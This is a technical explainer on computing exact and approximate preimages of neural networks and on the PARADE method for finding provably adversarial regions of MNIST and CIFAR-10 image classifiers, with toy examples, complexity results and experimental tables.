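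Working backwards from an output can find inputs that nobody would have thought to test. Forets and Schilling trained a small network to imitate the parabola x²/20 for x between −20 and 20, then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105. For the parabola itself, these are the x between 44.72 and 45.83 and the mirror image of that interval. For the network, they are the x from 68.46 to 71.48 and from −80.88 to −77.35, so both the position and the symmetry are wrong. They also noticed that most cases were empty in networks with many units per layer, so an exact method spends much of its time on activation patterns that yield no inputs.

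Matoba and Fleuret applied the idea to aircraft in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), to check that a network decides as intended. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), Zhang and colleagues compared exact and approximate preimages on nine collision-avoidance networks, each with 21 hidden units and the same input ranges. The exact preimage of one advisory took 131 polytopes on average, while an approximation that lies inside it needed 12 and was 564 times faster to compute. For another comparison, on a parking task with two inputs, they trained a network with just 20 hidden units so that the exact computation would be feasible.

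In *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022) use Gaussian elimination to derive a formula for the preimage. They have to solve 2^M systems for a layer of M units, and conclude that the exponential running time rules out large networks.

### One path through a program

Programmers faced the same problem long before neural networks became popular. A program with many "if" statements has a huge number of possible paths, and a test run follows only one. Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols instead of numbers and collects the conditions an input must satisfy to follow a given path. A solver can then look for an input on that path that causes an error.

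A ReLU is an "if" statement that returns z if z > 0 and 0 otherwise. Each path through the network is therefore one activation pattern, and the path condition is the list of inequalities on the zj from above. Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues used this to build a tool called DeepCheck, which they describe in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*. Exploring every path is infeasible, so DeepCheck follows only the path of one correctly classified image and treats one or two of its pixels as unknowns. It adds the condition that a wrong class gets the highest score, then passes all the conditions to a solver.

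The experiment used ten MNIST images, one per digit, and a small network with 92% accuracy. Every image had at least one pixel that could change the network's answer on its own without switching any ReLU. The images of 2, 3 and 6 had one such pixel each, and the image of 7 had 47. DeepCheck ranked pixels by their brightness times their coefficient in the predicted class's score, and never tried more than 21 before the first success, while scanning the image row by row took up to 516 tries.

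The formula that DeepCheck gives the solver already describes a symbolic adversarial example, because every input that satisfies it gets the same wrong label. With one free pixel, the formula describes an interval of brightness values, and with two, it describes a polygon. However, DeepCheck uses the solver to find only one solution.

Gopinath and colleagues also say that if the solver finds no solution, the network is provably robust to changes in the chosen pixels. This is true only for inputs that keep the original activation pattern. In the toy network, the original input (0.5, 0.25) turns the first unit off and the second on. No input with this pattern is adversarial, so the solver would find no solution even with both coordinates free, although three eighths of the square is adversarial.

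### Inputs with finitely many values

If each input feature can take only finitely many values, such as black or white, there is another exact description, which comes from logic and doesn't mention activation patterns. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) develops it for classifiers of any kind.

An explanation of an answer is a set of feature values that forces the answer, whatever the other features are, and from which one can't drop any value. A counterexample is the same thing for a wrong answer. Take three pixels a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and a classifier that answers "yes" if at least two of them are 1. The explanations of "yes" are

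- a = 1, b = 1
- a = 1, c = 1
- b = 1, c = 1

and the counterexamples are

- a = 0, b = 0
- a = 0, c = 0
- b = 0, c = 0.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every explanation breaks every counterexample, meaning that the two give different values to at least one feature. For example, "a = 1, b = 1" and "a = 0, c = 0" disagree about a. If an explanation and a counterexample agreed on every feature they both mention, some input would match both, and the classifier would have to give that input two different answers.

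This makes it possible to compute one list from the other. A counterexample has to contradict all three explanations. Setting a = 0 contradicts the first two, and then either b = 0 or c = 0 contradicts the third. If a is not 0, both b and c must be 0. These are the three counterexamples above, which logicians call minimal hitting sets.

Each counterexample is a box, with some features fixed and the others free. Together the boxes contain every input that gets the wrong answer, because one can start from any such input, with all its features fixed, and free features until a counterexample remains. In the example, the three boxes cover four of the eight inputs, and all three contain (0, 0, 0). To get an ordinary adversarial example for a given input, one takes a nearest counterexample and copies the free features from the input. For (1, 1, 0), a nearest counterexample is "a = 0, c = 0". Only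 a has to change, which gives (0, 1, 0).

The paper's experiment used networks that tell two handwritten digits apart in black-and-white images, with all pixels frozen except those in a small patch. For an image of a 5 with a 20-pixel patch, there were 20 explanations of one pixel each and a single counterexample, which sets the entire patch to white. So exactly one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to colour the patch makes the network classify the 5 as a 6. An attack that tried colourings at random would almost certainly miss it. The experiment had to be restricted to a patch because the number of explanations and counterexamples can grow exponentially, and the algorithm has to call a solver for an NP-hard problem at every step.

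### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram stores the answers for all inputs at once. Each node tests one feature and sends the input on to another node or to an answer, and nodes that lead to the same answers in all cases merge into one. For the classifier above:

```
test a:              a = 1 → test b (first)    a = 0 → test b (second)
test b (first):      b = 1 → yes               b = 0 → test c
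test b (second):     b = 1 → test c            b = 0 → no
test c:              c = 1 → yes               c = 0 → no
```

Four nodes are enough because after a and b, only the number of ones matters. Binarised networks, whose weights and hidden values are all +1 or −1, suit this representation because each unit compares a count with a threshold. For a unit with n inputs, the diagram only tracks the count so far, which takes at most n(n + 1)/2 nodes. For 784 black-and-white pixels, that is at most 307,720 nodes to cover 2^784 possible images. To compile a whole network, one builds a diagram for each unit and combines them layer by layer with logical operations. One then combines the result with a diagram of the perturbation set, such as "at most five pixels differ from the original". Counting the adversarial inputs then takes a single pass over the nodes.

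The combining step causes trouble on bigger networks, because a diagram for ten units may have to store ten counts at once. Ignatiev and colleagues name the exponential worst-case size as the main drawback of compilation. Binarising an existing network first doesn't help either, because the binarised version generally fails on different inputs from the original, as Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*.

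### How hard is the exact problem?

Sometimes the answer itself is too long to write down. The following function uses two ReLUs and one input x between 0 and 1:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

The tent function T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Applying T to its own output gives two peaks, and L layers of T give 2^(L−1) peaks. Suppose the network answers wrongly whenever the final value is above 1/2. With 20 layers, which use 40 ReLUs in total, the adversarial set consists of 524,288 separate intervals. No list of convex regions can describe this set exactly with fewer entries.

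It can be hard even to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions and produces an output that meets others. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. A "yes" answer can be checked quickly if the activation pattern is known, because linear programming can then find the input. Every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly can be translated into this one, so a fast method for all networks would also solve thousands of problems for which no one has found a fast method in decades.

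A small construction shows where the hardness comes from. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and build a network that adds up two sorts of terms:

- for each clause, ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3), which for values of 0 and 1 is zero exactly when the clause is true
- for each variable, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which for x between 0 and 1 is zero only at 0 and at 1.

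The sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the assignment makes every clause true. Deciding whether the network can output zero is therefore the same as deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is the best-known NP-complete problem.

For symbolic adversarial examples, we instead need to know whether *all* inputs in a region have a positive margin. In the construction, the output is positive on the whole cube exactly when the formula has no solution. A single input can refute the claim that the margin is positive throughout a region, but no known type of proof stays short for every region where the claim is true. (The problem is coNP-complete.) Finding the largest adversarial box is therefore hard too. If a program could always find the largest one within a given box, we could tell whether the given box is adversarial throughout by checking whether the program returned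 all of it.

All of this concerns the worst case, so a verifier can still do well on the networks people train. Branch and bound settled nearly all the MNIST images in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

Counting the inputs that violate a property is harder still. Marzari and colleagues prove that it is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. The result applies to inputs on a grid, since otherwise the number could be infinite. On the ten-by-ten grid for the toy network, the count is 35 out of 100. Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether a violation exists, because the count answers that question too. Marzari and colleagues stress that an NP-complete problem doesn't always have a #P-complete counting version. Their proof needs each solution of a formula to match exactly one violating input, as it does in the construction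 above. Listing all the violating inputs is at least as hard as counting them, because one could count the list. Practical work therefore uses approximate counts.

For continuous inputs, one would measure the volume of the adversarial set instead of counting its members, but computing the exact volume of even a single polytope is #P-hard when the number of dimensions is not fixed.

The 2020 version of *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* contains a result of a different sort, about the cost of finding a good region by sampling. It makes things as easy as possible. The adversarial set is itself a box that takes up a share σ of each side of the search region, an exact verifier is available, and the algorithm cuts away non-adversarial parts with m flat cuts in d dimensions. To keep at least a share V of the adversarial set, the expected number of samples per cut is at most

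1 / (σ^d · (1 − δ/σ − V^(1/m))),

where δ reflects how far the cuts are tilted from the true boundary. With d = m = 100, σ = 0.8 and no tilt, keeping 90% of the set takes about 4.7 trillion samples per cut, and keeping 95% takes twice as many. Tilt matters a great deal too. With ten cuts in ten dimensions, an error of 4 degrees still guarantees about 90% of the volume, but with a hundred cuts in a hundred dimensions, the same guarantee allows an error of only 0.12 degrees.

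The paper takes this as evidence that optimal regions take a lot of computation to find, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem. The formula is an upper limit on the samples one family of algorithms needs, so another algorithm, or even the same one, might need far fewer. It also doesn't prove that the problem is NP-hard. In practice, the factor σ^d makes it important to start the search from a box that fits the adversarial set tightly. Raising σ from 0.8 to 0.99 reduces the 4.7 trillion samples to about 2,600.

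## How does PARADE find one large adversarial region?

PARADE uses adversarial attacks to build a box that is too large, then shrinks it until a verifier can prove that every input left in it is adversarial. Whenever a proof fails, PARADE uses the verifier's linear lower bound on the margin to choose which part of the box to remove.

### The algorithm

The 2022 version takes a network, a correctly classified input, a target class and a perturbation set. The user also picks a number c between 0 and 1 and a small threshold τ.

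1. Run an attack such as PGD thousands of times from different starting points, and keep the results that the network assigns to the target class. The smallest box that contains them all is O. Set U = O.
2. Run the verifier on U. It returns a linear lower bound L on the margin, and the lowest value of L over U is the certification error e. If e is positive, return U.
3. If e is not positive, set p = c·|e|. If p is below τ, set p = 0.
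4. Replace U with a smaller box inside it on which L is at least −p everywhere, giving up as little size as possible. Go back to step 2.

In the 2020 experiments, Dimitrov and colleagues collected 5,000 adversarial examples with PGD and 5,000 more with the Frank–Wolfe method, a different gradient-based search. The box around such points also contains inputs that the network classifies correctly, which the later steps have to remove. Dimitrov notes that part of the true adversarial region may fall outside O, depending on how well the attack works. PARADE can't recover that part because U only shrinks.

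The number p controls how much to cut. With p = |e|, L already satisfies the condition on all of U, so the box would not change. With p = 0, L can't be negative anywhere in the new box, which is practically a proof. Values in between remove the worst part of the box and leave the rest for the next round. A larger c gives larger regions but takes more rounds, so Dimitrov and colleagues tuned c for each experiment to balance region size against running time.

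### Choosing the smaller box

Let L(x) = a1x1 + … + anxn + b, let the current box have limits li and ui, and call the new limits l'i and u'i. For pixel changes, PARADE solves a linear program:

maximise Σ (u'i − l'i)

subject to li ≤ l'i ≤ u'i ≤ ui for every i, and

b + Σ max(ai, 0)·l'i + Σ min(ai, 0)·u'i ≥ −p.

The left side of the last line is the minimum of L over the new box. It is linear in the new limits, so a standard solver can handle the problem even with the 1,568 unknowns of an MNIST image.

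An interval only needs narrowing at the end where L is lowest. Moving that end of side i inward by a distance d raises the minimum of L by |ai|·d.

The sum of widths counts every unit of width equally. The way to raise the minimum while losing the least total width is therefore to narrow the side with the largest |ai|, down to zero if necessary, before narrowing the side with the next largest.

For geometric changes, the box has only three or four sides, one for each parameter, such as the angle or the scaling factor. Here PARADE maximises the logarithm of the volume instead,

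Σ log(u'i − l'i),

under the same constraints. This objective isn't linear, so PARADE uses gradient steps. The logarithm falls without limit as any width approaches zero, so no side can vanish. At the optimum, each side that has been narrowed has a width proportional to 1/|ai|, which means that the box is narrow in the sensitive directions and wide in the others.

PARADE often first splits O into two or so equal pieces, because DeepG gives tighter bounds on smaller parameter ranges. It then shrinks each piece separately, which produces a small collection of boxes, and adds up their sizes.

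### A run on the toy network

Suppose the attacks have reached every part of the toy network's adversarial set. The box around the attacks is O = [0, 1] × [1/2, 1], meaning x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 from 1/2 to 1. A quarter of this box, the triangle where x1 + x2 is below 1, isn't adversarial.

Both hidden units are unstable on O. The first unit's input, z1 = x1 + x2 − 1, ranges from −1/2 to 1, so DeepPoly picks the lower line h1 ≥ z1. The second unit's input, z2 = x1 − x2, ranges from −1 to 1/2, which gives the upper line h2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/3. Together,

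g ≥ (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/3 = (2/3)x1 + (4/3)x2 − 4/3.

This is lowest at the corner (0, 1/2), where it equals −2/3.

First, we set p directly to 0. Both coefficients are positive, so the upper limits stay at 1. If w1 and w2 are the two widths, the condition becomes w1 + 2w2 ≤ 1. The area w1·w2 is largest when w1 = 1/2 and w2 = 1/4, which gives the region [1/2, 1] × [3/4, 1] with an area of 1/8.

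Now take c = 1/2, so that p = 1/3 in the first round. The condition loosens to w1 + 2w2 ≤ 3/2, and the largest box is [1/4, 1] × [5/8, 1]. The network still gets some of this box right, for example the corner (1/4, 5/8). The ranges of the two units are smaller than before, however, so the verifier can draw tighter lines. The new bound is

L(x) = (2/3)x1 + (4/3)x2 − 5/4,

which is higher than the old one by 1/12 everywhere, and the error is now −1/4. Setting p = 0 in the second round gives [7/16, 1] × [23/32, 1], with an area of about 0.158.

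More relaxed rounds before the final cut give larger boxes, but by less and less:

| Rounds with c = 1/2 before p = 0 | Error before the final cut | Final area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2/3 | 0.125 |
| 1 | −1/4 | 0.158 |
| 2 | −3/32 | 0.172 |
| 3 | −9/256 | 0.177 |

The areas approach 0.18. The largest box that fits in the adversarial set, [1/2, 1] × [1/2, 1], has area 1/4 (ignoring the ties along its lower edge). Nearly all of the gap comes from the verifier, because a single pass of DeepPoly can't verify any box with an area above about 0.181 on this network. A verifier that also splits the box could verify a larger one.

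### Why setting p = 0 at once is too greedy

The first L comes from lines that have to hold over all of O. When p = 0, PARADE chooses the new box as if these loose lines were exact. After the cut to [1/2, 1] × [3/4, 1], the old L has a minimum of 0. The earlier verification example used this same box, and there a fresh relaxation gave 1/6 and the true minimum was 1/4, so the cut removed more than it had to.

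With a slightly positive p, the search can even finish in one round. For c = 0.1, the first cut gives [0.45, 1] × [0.725, 1], which has area 0.151. The old L is negative at the lower-left corner, but the recomputed L is at least 1/12 on the whole box, so the verifier proves it immediately. This box is larger than the one from p = 0 and takes the same number of verifier runs.

The choice of objective can matter more than the choice of c. If we maximise the sum of widths in the toy with p = 0, the condition w1 + 2w2 ≤ 1 leads to w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, so the box collapses to the top edge of the square and has no area. A relaxed first round with c = 1/2 only delays the collapse, giving widths of 1 and 1/4, then 1 and 0. The linear program sets w2 to 0 because L is twice as sensitive to x2 as to x1, and no term in the objective penalises a width of zero.

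So the sum of widths is a poor substitute for volume, at least in two dimensions. The problem is smaller for images. PARADE measures the size of a pixel region by counting the distinct images in it, and a frozen pixel still has one value. Freezing it divides the count by the number of values it could have taken, while hundreds of other pixels may keep their full range. But the region doesn't include any changes to the frozen pixels, and changing the brightness of one of them by a single step might make the network answer correctly again.

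### Why the result is always adversarial

Any region PARADE returns is a symbolic adversarial example, as long as the verifier never accepts a false statement. The region is convex because it is a box. For pixel changes, the perturbation set is also a box. It contains every attack, so it also contains the smallest box around the attacks and every later U. PARADE returns U only after the verifier has proved that the network predicts the target class everywhere in U.

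This argument doesn't depend on the attacks, the value of c or the shrinking rule. Bad choices of these may produce a tiny region or waste time, but they can't produce a false proof.

When the cut uses p = 0, the old L is enough to prove that the target class never scores below its rival in the new box, because g(x) ≥ L(x) ≥ 0 for every x in that box. Requiring L to be at least some tiny positive number can also rule out ties. With more than two classes, the inequality must hold for the L of every rival class.

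### Does the loop finish?

Dimitrov and colleagues prove that the loop converges, assuming that shrinking the box never makes the verifier's bound worse. That is, if the verifier computes a bound L on a box and L' on a smaller box inside it, then L'(x) ≥ L(x) for every x in the smaller box.

The proof starts with the cut, which ensures that the old L is at least −c·|e| on the new box. By the assumption, the new L' is at least as high as L there, so the new error is at most c times the old one. After k rounds, the error is therefore at most c^k times the first one.

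If the first error is −100, with c = 0.65 and τ = 0.01, p falls below the threshold by the 22nd cut. PARADE then sets p = 0, and the next run of the verifier confirms the box. Setting p to 0 is necessary because the error would otherwise shrink geometrically without reaching zero. In the toy example, each round with c = 1/2 multiplies the error by 3/8, which is better than the guaranteed 1/2 but would still leave the error negative after any number of rounds.

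DeepPoly doesn't always satisfy the assumption, because it uses one of two lower lines for an unstable unit and may switch to the other when the box shrinks. For example, the margin ReLU(z) − 0.8z + 0.1, with a single input z, has a true minimum of 0.1 at z = 0.

- For z from −1 to 2, DeepPoly uses ReLU(z) ≥ z. The bound is 0.2z + 0.1, with a minimum of −0.1.
- For z from −1 to 0.9, it switches to ReLU(z) ≥ 0. The bound is −0.8z + 0.1, with a minimum of −0.62.

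The range is smaller, but the error is six times as large. When this happens, the theorem no longer limits the number of rounds. Any box PARADE returns still has a proof, however many rounds it took, and setting p = 0 always forces PARADE to stop.

L can be so imprecise on the first box that the loop fails to converge. This happened on two of the MNIST networks, where the first error was larger than 1,000 in magnitude. Dimitrov and colleagues suspect that the imprecision builds up because these networks are deep and wide. They first shrank all sides of O in the same proportion until the error was below 100, then started PARADE from the smaller box.

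### From a box to a polytope

PARADE has an optional second stage that looks for a polytope P containing the box U. It starts again from O and adds linear inequalities until the verifier can prove the remaining region. If an inequality would remove part of U, PARADE shifts it outwards until U is intact. Since the verifier has already proved U, P can't end up smaller than U.

In the toy example with U = [1/2, 1] × [3/4, 1], the first L is negative where x1 + 2x2 < 2. Removing this part from O leaves a triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 1/2) and (1, 1). Its area is 1/4, twice the area of U.

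PARADE also adds cuts meant to keep individual ReLUs on or off over the whole region, which spares the verifier a relaxation and makes L tighter. The second toy unit would be off throughout if we required x1 ≤ x2, but that would slice through U. The tightest version that spares U is x1 − x2 ≤ 1/4. The unit remains unstable, but its input now goes up to only 1/4 rather than 1/2, and its upper line drops from (z2 + 1)/3 to (z2 + 1)/5. This gives

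L(x) = (4/5)x1 + (6/5)x2 − 6/5.

After we cut off the part where this L is negative, the remaining polytope has corners (0, 1), (3/4, 1/2), (1, 3/4) and (1, 1). The area is 9/32, or about 0.281. The cut at the unit removed a little of the region at the lower right, and the tighter bound won back more than that elsewhere. The polytope covers exactly three quarters of the adversarial set and is larger than any box that fits in it. (At two of its corners the scores tie, so strictly one has to move the last cut inwards by a hair.)

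The larger region takes more computation. On a polytope, the verifier can't use the closed formula for the minimum of L, so it has to solve two linear programs for each unit that might be unstable, one for the unit's lower limit and one for its upper limit. These programs have only as many variables as the network has inputs, but there can be thousands of them in every round.

### The 2020 version learned its cuts from samples

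The first version of PARADE also began with a box around attacks, but instead of using L as a cutting line, it fitted each cut to sampled points, as follows.

1. Find the worst counterexample x* in the current region. This is either an input with the lowest margin that a Frank–Wolfe search can find, or the input where a linear program finds the lowest margin in the relaxed network. The real network may well misclassify the second kind of point, but as long as it stays in the region the proof fails.
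2. Find the point of the region that is farthest from x*, and place equally spaced points on the line between the two.
3. Draw random samples around each of these points, spread as widely as possible while enough of them are still counterexamples. Keep the counterexamples that lie in the region.
4. Use logistic regression to fit a flat boundary between these counterexamples and the original attacks. Add the boundary to the region as a new inequality, and try to verify again.

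The regression weighted each counterexample 100 times as heavily as an adversarial example, in order to exclude counterexamples even if that meant losing some adversarial inputs. It also reused counterexamples from the previous few rounds, because the samples from a single round tended to be too similar.

Sampling along a line is necessary because counterexamples can be extremely rare in a high-dimensional box. For one MNIST image, 100,000 uniform samples contained no counterexamples. Line sampling found 4,601, and five cuts were enough to produce a proved adversarial region.

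The cuts often became less effective as their number grew, so the 2020 version stopped after 30 or 50. If the region still failed verification, this version moved every boundary towards the coordinate-wise median of the attacks, each by the same fraction of its distance from that point, and used binary search to find the fraction needed. The 2022 version does not need the samples or the regression, because L is already a flat boundary and the verifier computes it anyway.

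### Shrinking all sides equally

A much simpler method, which Dimitrov and colleagues use as their baseline, is to shrink every side of O in the same proportion until the verifier succeeds. This uniform shrinking needs only a yes or no from the verifier, but it treats every direction alike, even if the network is sensitive to only a few of them.

In the toy example, shrinking O towards its centre (1/2, 3/4) gives [1/3, 2/3] × [2/3, 5/6], with an area of 1/18. A better verifier wouldn't help, because the box's lower-left corner touches the edge of the adversarial set. The shrinking also unnecessarily excludes the whole upper-right part of the square.

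The waste grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Reducing each of 784 sides by just 1% leaves about 0.04% of the volume.

### Adjusting every side by gradient

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, had already found a way to give each side its own width. They were looking for safe boxes, in which the network gives the right answer everywhere. Their box is centred on the input x and extends a distance εi in both directions along coordinate i. They maximise Σ log εi under the condition that, for every wrong class j,

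vj = (lower bound on the right score) − (upper bound on score j) − δ ≥ 0,

where δ is a small positive number.

If all the εi are equal, there is only one number to find and a binary search is enough. With hundreds of different εi, one needs to know which of them to change. The verifier's bounds depend on the εi through ordinary arithmetic, so Liu and colleagues differentiate them, just as one differentiates a network's loss during training. They then minimise

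−Σ log εi + Σ λj(vj − yj) + (ρ/2) Σ (vj − yj)²

by gradient descent. The first term rewards large boxes, and the other two penalise failed proofs. The number yj is never negative and absorbs the surplus if vj is comfortably positive, so the method isn't penalised for proving more than necessary. After each round, it adds ρ(vj − yj) to the multiplier λj, which increases the pressure on conditions that are still violated. This is called the augmented Lagrangian method. Its advantage over a plain penalty is that ρ doesn't have to become enormous.

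Gradient descent usually ends close to a valid box, so in the last step Liu and colleagues repeatedly multiply all the εi by 0.99 until every condition holds. This is a form of uniform shrinking, and in 784 dimensions it greatly reduces the box's volume if repeated more than a few times.

On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with three layers of 100 units, the geometric mean of the separate widths was 1.18 times the best uniform width. Over 784 pixels, that makes the volume about 10^57 times as large. For an adversarially trained version of the network, the factor was 2.4 per pixel. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that such a network is insensitive to many pixels that don't matter for the answer, since the box can be very wide in those directions.

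Replacing the correct class with the target class lets this method find adversarial boxes. Dimitrov and colleagues made this change and started the method and PARADE from the same O. PARADE found far larger boxes in a similar time.

Fixing the box's centre may limit a method of this kind. In the toy, a box centred on the attack point (0.9, 0.6) can't extend above x2 = 0.7, because its lower edge would then drop below 1/2, where the network is right. Li, Ji and colleagues remove this restriction for safe boxes in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*. Their method, Amoeba, gives each coordinate separate distances to the left and right and maximises the sum of the logarithms of the full widths. Their example is a classifier on the numbers from 0 to 1 that changes its answer at 0.5. Around the input 0.3, the largest symmetric safe interval goes from 0.1 to 0.5, while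 the largest asymmetric one goes from 0 to 0.5. PARADE's boxes can also be asymmetric, because each limit moves independently.

The gradient methods have an advantage within a single step, because their derivative accounts for how narrowing a side tightens the verifier's lines. PARADE keeps L fixed during each cut and accounts for the tighter lines only when it runs the verifier again, which is why it needs the relaxation p. But PARADE never has to differentiate the verifier, so it can use any verifier that returns a linear bound. The same loop works with DeepPoly for pixel changes and DeepG for rotations.

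## How large are the regions PARADE found, and what do the counts mean?

On the largest network in its 2022 tests, PARADE found regions containing a median of about 10^573 adversarial images. Dimitrov and colleagues tested five networks, three on MNIST digits and two on CIFAR-10 photographs. The smallest, 8×200, has 1,610 neurons, with eight layers of 200 and a final layer of ten. The other four are MNIST and CIFAR-10 versions of ConvSmall and ConvBig, which are convolutional networks, meaning they apply the same small grid of weights across the whole image. The largest is ConvBig for CIFAR-10, which has 62,464 neurons and is the only one that was adversarially trained.

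For each network, the PARADE experiments used the first 100 test images, leaving out those the network misclassified. The attacks targeted one wrong class at a time, so a single image can yield several regions. ε was set separately for each network, at a value where the attack sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Between 18% and 42% of the correctly classified images were attackable. Because ε varies, region sizes can't be used to rank the networks by robustness. ConvSmall has by far the largest regions of the MNIST networks, but its ε of 0.12 is more than twice that of the other two.

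### Pixel changes

Each search began with a box around 5,000 adversarial examples, half from PGD and half from the Frank–Wolfe method. The parameter c started at 0.99, so that the first cuts removed very little, and fell by 1% each round. If c stayed at 0.99, the convergence theorem would guarantee a 10,000-fold reduction of the error only after 917 rounds, whereas with the falling c it takes 43.

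A search counted as successful if the proved region held more than 1,000 images. This is a low threshold, because a box in which ten pixels can take two values each and all the others are fixed already holds 2^10, or 1,024, images.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Attackable pairs of image and wrong class | Proved by uniform shrinking | Median size | Proved by PARADE (box) | Median size | Average time |
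|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,610 | 0.045 | 53 | 41 | 10^24 | 53 | 10^121 | 114 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | 0.12 | 32 | 31 | 10^339 | 32 | 10^494 | 74 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.05 | 29 | 15 | 10^9 | 28 | 10^137 | 880 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4,852 | 0.006 | 44 | 28 | 10^360 | 44 | 10^486 | 113 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 36 | 26 | 10^380 | 36 | 10^573 | 404 s |

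PARADE succeeded on 193 of the 194 pairs, and uniform shrinking on 141. In PARADE's one failure, the starting box already held fewer than 1,000 images, so shrinking it could not have helped. On the MNIST networks, uniform shrinking took 2.2 to 2.4 times as long as PARADE. The experiments ran on a 16-core server.

The baseline's median of 10^9 on MNIST ConvBig may understate the typical size of the regions it found. It failed on 14 of the 29 pairs, so if the median includes the failures, 10^9 is the size of the smallest region the baseline found.

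The table in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* gives an average of 404 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, for the regions of 10^573 images. The paper's introduction gives about two minutes for the same result, which is closer to the table's average for the smaller CIFAR-10 network. The table is the safer source.

The regions vary a lot in size. The paper has pictures of twelve pixel regions from four of the networks, all larger than the median for their network. On MNIST ConvSmall, for example, the pictured regions hold 10^520, 10^652 and 10^708 images, compared with a median of 10^494.

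### How much do the polytopes add?

PARADE's optional second stage extends each box to a polytope. Counting the images in a polytope is computationally hard, so Dimitrov and colleagues give lower and upper bounds. The lower bound is the number of images in the proved box inside the polytope, and the upper bound is the number in the smallest box that contains the polytope.

| Network | Polytope size (median limits) | Average time |
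|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8×200 | 10^121 to 10^191 | 1,556 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 10^494 to 10^561 | 141 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 10^137 to 10^173 | 5,636 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 10^486 to 10^543 | 264 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 10^573 to 10^654 | 610 s |

The upper limits may be far too high. A right-angled triangle fills half of the smallest box around it. A corner cut off a cube, the three-dimensional equivalent, fills a sixth, and the ten-dimensional equivalent fills one part in 3,628,800. A polytope with hundreds of dimensions can therefore be vastly smaller than the box around it. The polytopes contain more than the boxes, but we can't tell from these figures how much more. On 8×200, finding the extra images took nearly fourteen times as much computing time.

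### Rotations, scalings and shifts

For geometric changes, Dimitrov and colleagues switched to networks trained with DiffAI, a method that makes them less sensitive to such changes, because ordinary networks were more sensitive to these than to pixel changes. Each experiment combined three or four parameters, such as a rotation of up to 17 degrees either way, a scaling of up to 18% and a slight slant (shear). Random sampling was the best known attack for these transformations, so the researchers drew 15,000 random settings for three parameters and 50,000 for four, and put the starting box around the ones that fooled the network.

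The baseline cuts the starting box into a grid of smaller boxes instead of shrinking it, then tries to prove each one. The grid has enough boxes that the baseline takes about as long as PARADE or longer.

| Network | Changes | Attackable pairs | Baseline | PARADE | Time (PARADE) | Median limits on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | rotation, scaling, shear | 54 | 10 | 51 | 774 s | 10^96 to 10^195 |
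| MNIST ConvSmall | scaling, shift | 56 | 5 | 51 | 521 s | 10^71 to 10^160 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | scaling, rotation, brightness | 48 | 2 | 40 | 370 s | 10^70 to 10^455 |
| MNIST ConvBig | rotation, scaling, shear | 50 | 9 | 44 | 835 s | 10^77 to 10^205 |
| MNIST ConvBig | scaling, shift | 46 | 2 | 42 | 441 s | 10^64 to 10^174 |
| MNIST ConvBig | scaling, rotation, brightness | 52 | 2 | 46 | 537 s | 10^119 to 10^545 |
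| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | rotation, scaling, shear | 29 | 1 | 29 | 1,369 s | 10^599 to 10^1173 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | scaling, shift | 32 | 1 | 32 | 954 s | 10^66 to 10^174 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | scaling, rotation, brightness | 25 | 1 | 21 | 1,481 s | 10^513 to 10^2187 |

Overall, PARADE succeeded on 356 of 392 pairs, while the baseline succeeded on 33. The gap is much wider than for pixel changes, probably because a grid of small pieces still includes every correctly classified part of the starting box, and no verifier can prove those parts adversarial.

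The sizes in the last column can't be counts of distinct rotated and scaled images, though they look like it, because there aren't that many. Consider an MNIST image transformed using three parameters. The transformed image, rounded to 256 brightness levels, changes only when one of its 784 pixels crosses one of the 255 boundaries between levels. These crossings form about 200,000 surfaces in the three-dimensional space of parameters. If the surfaces were flat, they could divide the space into at most about 10^15 pieces, with one image each. Real ones are curved, which raises the limit, but not to anywhere near 10^96.

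The count is so much larger because it includes every image in DeepG's relaxation, which lets the pixels vary independently. Nearly all the counted images are therefore ones that no rotation or scaling produces. They are still adversarial, since the verifier's proof covers them too. But the parameter ranges, such as "4 to 7 degrees", would be a better measure of how much a geometric region covers.

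### The choice of c

Dimitrov and colleagues repeated one of these experiments, scaling and shift on MNIST ConvBig, with five values of c. There were 46 attackable pairs.

| c | Regions proved | Median limits on size | Average time | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25 | 10^59 to 10^167 | 264 s | 1.6 |
| 0.55 | 36 | 10^52 to 10^162 | 333 s | 2.9 |
| 0.65 | 42 | 10^64 to 10^174 | 441 s | 4.5 |
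| 0.75 | 44 | 10^67 to 10^181 | 585 s | 6.7 |
| 0.85 | 44 | 10^113 to 10^199 | 871 s | 10.6 |

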